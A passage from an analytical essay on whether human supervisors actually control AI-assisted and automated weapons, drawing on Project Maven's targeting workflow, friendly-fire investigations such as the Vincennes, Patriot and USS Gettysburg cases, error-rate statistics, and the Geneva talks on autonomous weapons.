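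Sending messages may take attention away from the battle, or people who understand less may send more questions. Buchler and colleagues didn't have the contents of the emails, so couldn't tell which explanation was right. They also counted unanswered quiz questions as wrong, so a busy officer who skipped some would have looked less aware than they were. The exercise therefore gives little reason to limit email, but it casts doubt on the assumption that sharing more information makes a whole staff better informed.

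The kind of information matters as well as the amount. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes earlier experiments in which people used software that recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. When the software gave more information about its recommendations, people were generally better at judging when to rely on them, and no slower. A supervisor may gain more from knowing why a weapon chose a target than from another video feed.

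### Software that sorts images and suggests targets

Software can reduce how much video analysts have to watch. In 2013, RAND researchers recommended using it to direct analysts' attention to significant video frames (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*). They also wanted standard tests on footage with known answers.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds. According to CSIS, the version used by the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user goes through roughly these steps:

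1. Image-recognition software finds a possible target and draws a yellow box around it.
2. The user accepts or rejects the software's label.
3. The software ranks the weapons that could strike the target, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user sends the request up the chain of command for approval.
5. After the strike, the user checks the result on video.

Before Maven, analysts had to move this information between separate systems by hand, and some of it came as printouts from terminals in different places. A Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Fewer transfers mean fewer chances to copy something wrongly, regardless of how well the software recognises targets.

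The best-known measure of the Maven Smart System's effect on staffing comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise on practice targets with a real war, and it leaves out how many mistakes each cell made.

Figures for the pace of targeting are harder to compare because they count different things. In March 2026, the head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, says it could process 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards (GZERO Media, *How the US military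 uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026).

CSIS reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson cautioned that AI may not be the reason, since more aircraft and a target list prepared in advance would also raise the number.

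### More checking or more targets

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated in 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the time people spent analysing each target would depend on how many more targets they handled.

| Targets per person, compared with before | Time to analyse each target |
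|---|---|
| The same number | 100 minutes |
| 10 times as many | 10 minutes |
| 33 times as many | 3 minutes, as before |
| 50 times as many | 2 minutes |
| 100 times as many | 1 minute |

If staffing stayed the same, the tenfold increase that CSIS reports for Iran would leave people more time for each target than they used to have. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS claimed that language models had made targeting another five times faster, which would bring the total increase to fiftyfold and the analysis time to two minutes. The Scarlet Dragon cell did the work of 100 times as many people, which corresponds to one minute of analysis.

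These calculations are rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely, many of the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell probably had other jobs, and software now does part of the analysis. But the calculations suggest that very large gains in speed can't come only from gathering data faster, and that people must also be spending less time judging each target.

Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, less than the 90-second check in the earlier examples. By 2024, soldiers could pass a target through the system in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

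CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its figures are about speed and staffing. Officials seem to have published no comparable figures on how long people spend checking a target or how many wrong ones they reject. Manson describes an artillery targeter who at first doubted the software but came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had picked each target. Someone working this way is no longer using the time the software saves to check targets, though this is one soldier's account and he may have been right nearly every time.

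Training is also short. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes plans in 2026 for a standard eight-hour operator course. Operators may learn the menus in that time without fully understanding the system. Patriot crews interviewed in 2019 considered an incomplete understanding of their own system the greatest danger to a mission.

### What the software leaves out

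There is a good case for sorting software despite these doubts. It doesn't get tired on a night shift, and it can examine footage that nobody would otherwise watch. It should also reduce the prevalence effect, since an analyst who sees only marked images will find real objects in many of them.

Experiments don't always show the expected benefit from software that marks likely targets. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had 36 trained military personnel search sonar images of the sea floor for mine-like threats. When rested, they found 79.4% of the targets with software that circled likely ones and 78.7% without it. The software was imperfect, like the systems in service, and people accepted about a quarter of its false alarms.

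The participants then stayed awake for 24 hours and kept using the software. They still found 78.3% of the targets in the last session. The software may have protected them from fatigue, but Smith and colleagues did not test tired people without it. By the end, the participants had become more confident in their false alarms. Naval commanders use such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a tired analyst can mislead the next person in the chain even while finding as many targets as before.

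Maven's ability to detect what people miss may have contributed to civilian deaths in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, and most surveillance was directed at the compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it before the attack.

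Shabibi also examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The military doesn't disclose which strikes used the software, so outsiders can't separate its effect from other changes in the campaign.

The strongest objection is that a supervisor who looks only at the marked image can reject a bad label but can't notice a civilian who isn't in the picture. Software trained to find vehicles and weapons may mark a truck beside a house but not the family that went indoors ten minutes earlier. Maven does outline friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, which helps if someone has entered them correctly. Smith and colleagues also warn that people may stop searching once they have checked the software's suggestions, because they assume it has found everything.

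Unit commanders could reduce this problem by having analysts regularly review random samples of the footage that the software did not flag, and by showing supervisors footage from the minutes before a target was marked. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and developers then improved it. Both measures would take analysts' time, and a unit that has cut its targeting cell to 20 people would have little to spare.

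## What accident investigations found

Much of what is known about how supervisors fail with real weapons comes from inquiries into attacks on the wrong target, because experiments rarely put lives at risk. Investigators can often use logs, recordings and witnesses to reconstruct what a crew saw and did minute by minute. In most of these cases a person decided to fire, and only the Patriot batteries attacked automatically unless someone stopped them. But all the crews judged their targets mainly from screens and other people's reports.

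### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off for Dubai. The ship's Aegis system used radar and computers to track and classify aircraft and match weapons to them.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | The airliner leaves Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also use. The Vincennes detects it almost at once. |
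| About 10:20 | The captain learns of a possible Iranian F-14 fighter. |
| 10:20 to 10:24 | The airliner doesn't answer radio warnings. Operators report that it is descending towards the ship, although Aegis has it climbing. |
| 10:24 | The Vincennes fires two missiles and kills all 290 people aboard. |

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had supplied correct data. Investigators mainly blamed human error under stress and suggested that the crew had fitted the evidence to the attack they expected.

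*Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, describes how the displays may have misled the crew of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A nearby ship, USS Sides, was tracking the airliner under a different number. Aegis may have merged the two tracks, kept the Sides's number, and given the Vincennes's original number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about the original number would have heard that the aircraft was descending.

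Aegis also showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator that would show the direction of change. The operators may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude. None of these explanations is certain.

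Officers on the Sides, which had older equipment, correctly judged that the airliner was no threat, but their ship wasn't in a gun battle. The accident prompted the TADMUS research.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot crews were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, Patriot software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and British investigators estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. The crew let the engagement go ahead, and it killed both airmen. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

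On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, reconstructed the sequence in Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*:

1. After the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Commanders wanted a second look before anything fired.
2. The system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, because of radar interference.
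3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile there, and hit the F-18.

The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Because of the safeguard, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. A supervisor who has lost track of what the machine will do next can start an attack by accident, even with the power to stop one.

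An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias. He doubts the launch crew knew they had engaged an F-18, since their screen had shown a ballistic missile. His earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), had described the F-18 itself as misclassified. The difference matters because a crew can check a real aircraft's track for oddities, but a false track gives them no aircraft to recognise.

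### Hawley's explanation

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and in a nuclear war officials would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its rules too rigid for ambiguous cases, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

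This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that were too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army came home "very full of itself", in Hawley's words, and began to rely on the mode while cutting crew experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers. A senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

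The Army's chief of air defence, Michael Vane, asked after the accidents how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people can't stay highly vigilant for that long when nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, the crew also face the out-of-the-loop problem.

Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army certified them when they carried out the steps correctly. They had little practice with difficult cases that would have taught them when to doubt the software. Hawley adds that soldiers need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system usually moved them on sooner.

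He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew that can't tell when the software is wrong will let almost every engagement proceed, so the battery behaves much as it would with nobody at the console. He says officials often thought "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet the legal requirement for "positive human control". He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

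The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires crews to consent to each engagement. But according to Hawley, training did not become much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script. He doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm people approving each shot.

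The evidence for inadequate training is strong. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The evidence that long, dull watches caused these accidents is weaker, since nobody measured the crews' attention. The F-18 was lost during an engagement, because of confusion about the mode, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado seem to have looked at a wrong label and believed it. Hawley had also been warning about automation for years and may have been quick to see the accidents as confirmation. But his warning, written 11 years before the accidents, is still better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards.

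### Software and procurement

*Machine Failing* argues that inquiries concentrate on the last few minutes before an accident and neglect decisions that contractors and officials made years earlier. The military usually buys software in fixed stages, from requirements through design to testing, and operators first try it near the end, when large changes are too expensive. The article traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to this process.

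In the Patriot case, the identification fault had already appeared in training exercises. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had made a robust fix. The false missile track probably arose because several Patriot radars operating close together were following the same aircraft. A better-trained crew might have questioned the track, but with working software they would not have needed to.

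In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The computer had been running for so long that a small timing error had grown large enough to spoil its tracking. The crew probably could not have prevented this by watching the screen more closely. Engineers had already written a correction, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the system for long periods without a restart.

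Hawley largely agrees. His team traced the crews' failings to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and criticised the habit of automating everything possible and leaving people to supervise the rest. The two accounts differ mainly over what to fix first. Better software would make fewer errors, but it would still make some, and a crew that has learned to trust the system is poorly prepared to catch them.

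Who gets the official blame for an accident depends partly on who investigates it. According to *Machine Failing*, military officers usually run the investigation boards and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built the ship's Aegis system.

### The Uruzgan convoy

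Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. American special forces and Afghan troops were nearby, and their commander feared the vehicles carried fighters.

Within about the first hour, video analysts in Florida reported at least one child in the group. The Predator crew doubted it, and over the next few hours told the ground commander about men of fighting age and possible weapons. The children came to be described as "adolescents" in the reports. The convoy turned away from the troops. At about 8:45, American helicopter crews attacked on the commander's orders, and stopped when they realised there were women among the passengers. Counts of the civilian dead range from 15 to 23.

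Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting and command posts that failed to give the ground commander evidence that the convoy was no threat. Military officials later told the New York Times that information overload had contributed, because the crew were watching video while handling radio calls and dozens of chat messages.

Overload could plausibly explain why information got lost between so many channels, but the crew received the most important message and disputed it. They seem to have expected insurgents and demanded more proof of a child than of a rifle. Fewer messages might have given them more time to look, but would not necessarily have made them more willing to believe the analysts.

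### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then put its air defences on alert in case the United States retaliated. It didn't close its airspace, and several airliners left Tehran safely that morning. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off at 6:12. Less than three minutes later, a Revolutionary Guard unit fired a missile at it, then a second about half a minute after the first. All 176 people aboard died.

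Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned their launcher after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator tried to report it to a command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the approval the rules required. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

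The approval requirement did not protect the airliner because the operator could still launch when nobody answered. A weapon that physically could not fire without a reply would have been safer for the airliner, but an enemy could disable it by jamming the radio.

The inquiry's independence is doubtful, since Iran was investigating its own forces. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It held both the crew and Iran's senior officials responsible, the officials partly because they had kept the airspace open.

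### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for a carrier group in the Red Sea, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with missiles and drones. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and other coverage of the Navy's inquiry give the following sequence of events for 21 December, with times in Universal Time.

| Time | What happened |
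|---|---|
| About 17:00 | American jets take off to attack Houthi targets. The Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis strike back sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some jets to defence. |
| Shortly before 23:25 | The jets return while the cruiser's combat information center is changing shifts. A helicopter landing limits the ship's radar coverage, and the system that identifies friendly aircraft malfunctions. |
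| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at a returning F-18, whose two crew eject. Someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." |
| 23:26 | A missile aimed at another F-18 narrowly misses. |
| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain still gives no order to cease fire. |

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its screens showed the Navy's jets as "unknown". Its officers thought all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The crew on duty did not know that the identification system had failed (TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). When that system is down, an aircraft's failure to identify itself is very weak evidence that it is a threat.

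The Navy's inquiry judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had lost track of the situation, and his team couldn't help him regain his understanding of it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the duty of colleagues to challenge a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days.

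Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group had spent several hours defending itself that night, so the crew were hardly bored. The inquiry mentioned physiological and psychological factors that may have reduced the watch team's understanding, but the public accounts don't include measurements of fatigue.

Investigators also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This is probably true of the group, but no single person had all the information. The pilots could see the missile coming, a legal adviser on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks on the display, and the officers on the cruiser saw unknown aircraft approaching.

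The Aegis software also had faults. A Navy official told TWZ that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the accident. The Navy held the captain responsible for a misjudgement, and some of these corrections should make similar misjudgements less likely.

### Friendly fire in 2026

Three American F-15s went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation. Sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was involved, which would mean that a pilot rather than a ground battery made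 the mistake. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three as friendly-fire losses.

An American F-16 was shot down near Iran on 4 December, and Gordon (2026) reported in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that another American fighter was believed responsible. No detailed inquiry into the shootdown appears to be public, so it is not yet publicly known what the people involved saw or missed.

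### How often supervision fails

Accident reports can show how a failure can happen, but not how often, because investigators start from the failures. Investigators list the shift change on the Gettysburg among the circumstances, but ships change shifts every day, usually without incident. To find out whether handovers raise the risk, a researcher would have to compare them with the rest of the watch over many ordinary nights.

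The Patriot's record in 2003 comes closest to a base rate, meaning the share of all comparable cases that are errors. Hawley calculates an error rate of 18% for American units, which hit friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements and were correct in the other nine. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements, but one of those incidents involved the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at.

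With so few engagements, 18% is a very rough estimate. If each engagement had the same independent chance of error, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. Even a perfect record would have proved little. After n engagements without an error, the highest error rate that remains plausible at the same level of confidence is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 11 engagements, this is 24%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a crew would need about 300 engagements in a row without an error.

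The error rate depends even more on the choice of denominator. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootings in a million observations would be a tiny rate. But because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, a system that almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile could still be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

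Air Force Times reports that the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg accident. This suggests that much of the fighting went right, but the figure doesn't show how often crews decided to fire or how often they correctly held fire on friendly jets.

These figures don't give the supervisor's miss rate, because an accident count includes only the errors the supervisor missed. Two friendly aircraft shot down could mean that Patriot's software made two errors and the crews missed both, or that it made 40 and the crews caught 38. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991 but gives no count.

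Accident investigations leave out the cases where a supervisor prevented an accident. Armed forces could start to fill this gap by recording every time a crew overrides the weapon or holds fire, and checking later whether the crew was right. These records would still miss errors that nobody discovered.

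## What official texts and their critics claim about supervision

Armed forces are under little legal pressure to keep such records, because governments have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The texts from these talks often mention human judgement and control but contain very little about how much one person can supervise.

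### The Geneva report of September 2026

Over three years, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings to write "elements of an instrument", material that states could later turn into a treaty or a weaker agreement. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The text is non-binding, and according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

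An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has more detail about the supervisor (the initials stand for the expert group and for lethal autonomous weapons systems). Under this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary for the use of these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
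- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself

Under the draft, states should also train operators, give them understandable interfaces, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The draft doesn't specify how many weapons one operator may supervise, how long a watch may last or how much time an operator must have to decide. The limit on engagements comes closest to capping the workload, since a weapon that may attack only twice gives its supervisor at most two attacks to judge. But the limit applies to each weapon, so a commander could still put one person in charge of 50 such weapons, with up to 100 attacks to judge.

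The final report has fewer safeguards than the earlier text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it criticised Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, summarised the adopted report at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor in den Bosch's summary mentions a limit on a supervisor's workload.

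One change concerns what operators know. The December draft would have had states ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September, the chair told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that his new wording would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood" (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). His summary of the adopted report uses the same idea. A state could arguably meet this standard with a clear manual, even if the crew on duty had not understood it.

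Negotiators also changed the order of the words, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both words. On the last evening, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that it reads the wording as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a supervisor may look away for a length of time that nobody has defined.

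In the same session, the chair explained which weapons the text covers by distinguishing an order to attack a particular formation that officers have identified from an order to attack a category of targets, within which the weapon chooses. A play that sends drones after any rocket launcher inside a boundary would therefore count as autonomous. The swarm sent after scattered tanks in the earlier example might not, so the provisions on supervision might not apply to its operator.

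### The two-year mandate

In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave a group of experts two more years. Anews reports that the group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the missed opportunity to start negotiating a binding treaty.

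The reported mandate does not rule out a limit on workload, but the largest military powers are unlikely to propose one. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia had said in September that human control is important and that each state should decide what forms it takes.

### American policy

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

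The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". This definition does not depend on workload or fatigue, so it includes someone watching 40 weapons at the end of a night shift.

American officials have defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. In Geneva, they also objected to treating "human judgment and control" as settled law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records their view that the term is new and that the law of armed conflict does not require it.

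| | Geneva draft of December 2025 | US directive of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons per supervisor | No limit | No limit |
| Length of a watch | No limit | No limit |
| Time to decide | No minimum, but someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must disable itself | No minimum, but the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it before unacceptable damage |
| Training | Required | Required |
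| Displays | Understandable | Readily understandable to trained operators |

Some flexibility is reasonable, since no single figure could suit both a ship's missile defence and a slow underwater vehicle hunting for mines. But a text could set a method for working out the figure, and neither text does. An inspector who found an exhausted crew supervising too many weapons could not cite a breach of either text, as long as the crew had finished their training.

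### Sharkey's levels of control

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter standard in the 2010s. He ranked five ways of dividing control of an attack between a person and a computer.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | The computer lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
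| 3 | The computer chooses a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The computer chooses a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The computer chooses and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

At the top level, the person must know the situation in the target area when the attack happens, notice any change since the planning, and have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom it might harm. They must also be able to stop it quickly. Sharkey set a similar condition for choosing targets from a list, because people who are rushed or distracted tend to take whichever one the computer put first.

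He rejected approval mainly because of automation bias, and he rejected vetoes because a short deadline leaves no time for doubt. Attacking unless somebody objects also reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

His requirement of time and attention is more convincing than his ranking of the levels of control. A commander who plans 50 attacks an hour is formally at the top level but has only 72 seconds for each, while an operator who receives a single proposal from the computer could examine it thoroughly with ten minutes and a second source of information. Requiring human approval also worked best in Ruff's drone simulations, and it can be a real check if the person has time to refuse.

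### The argument from overload

The case that an overloaded supervisor controls a weapon in name only goes as follows:

1. A supervisor controls an attack only if they can notice an error, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm is done.
2. Each engagement therefore takes some of the supervisor's time and attention.
3. A person has a limited amount of both, and too many weapons, too long a watch or too little time to decide can demand more than they have.
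4. Under such a load, the supervisor lets through errors that they have the formal power to stop.
5. So under such a load, the supervisor doesn't control the weapon, whatever the orders say.

There is strong evidence that people are limited as supervisors. Detection falls during long watches, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and operators in simulators lose track of drones that need their attention. The inference that people who miss errors have no control is weaker. People searching for tools still found 69% of the rarest targets, and a supervisor who did as well would be worth having. Supervision becomes purely nominal only when the crew catch hardly any more errors than would be caught without them.

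So control comes in degrees, and this is not an argument against every supervised weapon. But an official who cites a supervisor as the reason a weapon is under control should be able to say roughly what share of the weapon's errors that person would catch, and nobody appears to have published such a figure for any weapons crew.

### Better displays could raise the limit

Engineers can reply that limits on attention come mostly from bad equipment. Software that marked abnormal readings let Porat's operators supervise up to 15 drones each, and one commander at Fort Campbell directed about 90 real robots. A legal maximum of four vehicles based on experiments from the early 2000s would have been out of date within 20 years.

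Any fixed number of vehicles would become outdated, as the reply says. But the displays in these examples helped people notice faults that the computer could detect, or move vehicles without steering each one. They weren't designed to show when the computer had mistaken a bus for a military truck with high confidence.

A display that shortened the check itself would help with that problem. In the earlier capacity calculation, one person could supervise only two weapons when each check took five minutes, and halving the check would raise this to five. Anyone who makes the claim would have to show that people catch as many errors in the shorter check, because a display can also save time by making it easier to agree.

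### Control before launch

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt argues that control doesn't have to take place during the attack. She draws on the advance directives that patients write while well, to set out which treatments to give or withhold if they later can't decide. She says commanders could likewise write "advance control directives" for weapons that act too fast, or wait too long, for a person to follow. The commander would do the slow, careful thinking beforehand and remain responsible for the result.

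Limits on area, time and targets have the advantage of not depending on a supervisor's alertness, and an officer planning an operation may have hours to set them, while a supervisor has only seconds to act. The Geneva draft applies the same idea by restricting how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes.

A doctor reads a patient's advance directive at the bedside and judges whether the patient's condition is one the patient had in mind, but nobody makes that judgment when a weapon applies its own directive. The Patriot units that put their launchers on standby in 2003 hadn't foreseen that a later order to get ready would fire an interceptor. Preparing instructions in advance doesn't eliminate workload either, since the commanders at Fort Campbell were busiest when preparing plays.

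Devitt's approach works best where little can change between the order and the attack. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC made a related proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object all day, but a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so an order to attack it that was right when the commander wrote it could be wrong by the time of the strike. Negotiators had dropped this restriction from the draft, and the ICRC wanted it back.

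If control lies entirely in the earlier orders, officials should defend the weapon by describing those orders, because the person at the screen would add little to their case.

### Certifying the weapon

Missy Cummings, whose experiments measured how operators lose track of drones, has argued for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. Because people are slow and unreliable monitors, she would put more effort into proving that a weapon works before anyone uses it.

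The earlier calculation about rare errors supports her view, since a more accurate machine let fewer mistakes through even though the supervisor caught a smaller share. In the 1991 Dhahran failure, a software correction would have helped, but closer attention from the crew probably would not have.

Showing that a weapon's error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 engagements without a mistake, ten times as many as showing it is below 1%. A software update could mean repeating the tests. The tests would also have to resemble combat, against an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon. Delegates in Geneva argued over this too, and a United Nations transcript records Australia asking for the word "realistic" to be restored before "simulations".

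Certification also needs a standard. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability requirements essential to meaningful control, but the final report dropped these and other references. States that want to rely more on testing than on supervisors weakened their own case by cutting the requirements. Certifiers could also test the weapon and its crew together, so that certification would again account for the supervisor's workload.

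### Soldiers misjudge too

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and always acts on good judgement. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, insisting on human judgement could lead to more civilian deaths.

Good evidence supports his description of soldiers. The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct data, and police officers shot more surrendering suspects when the officers were anxious. A fair comparison would judge an autonomous weapon against people who make such errors.

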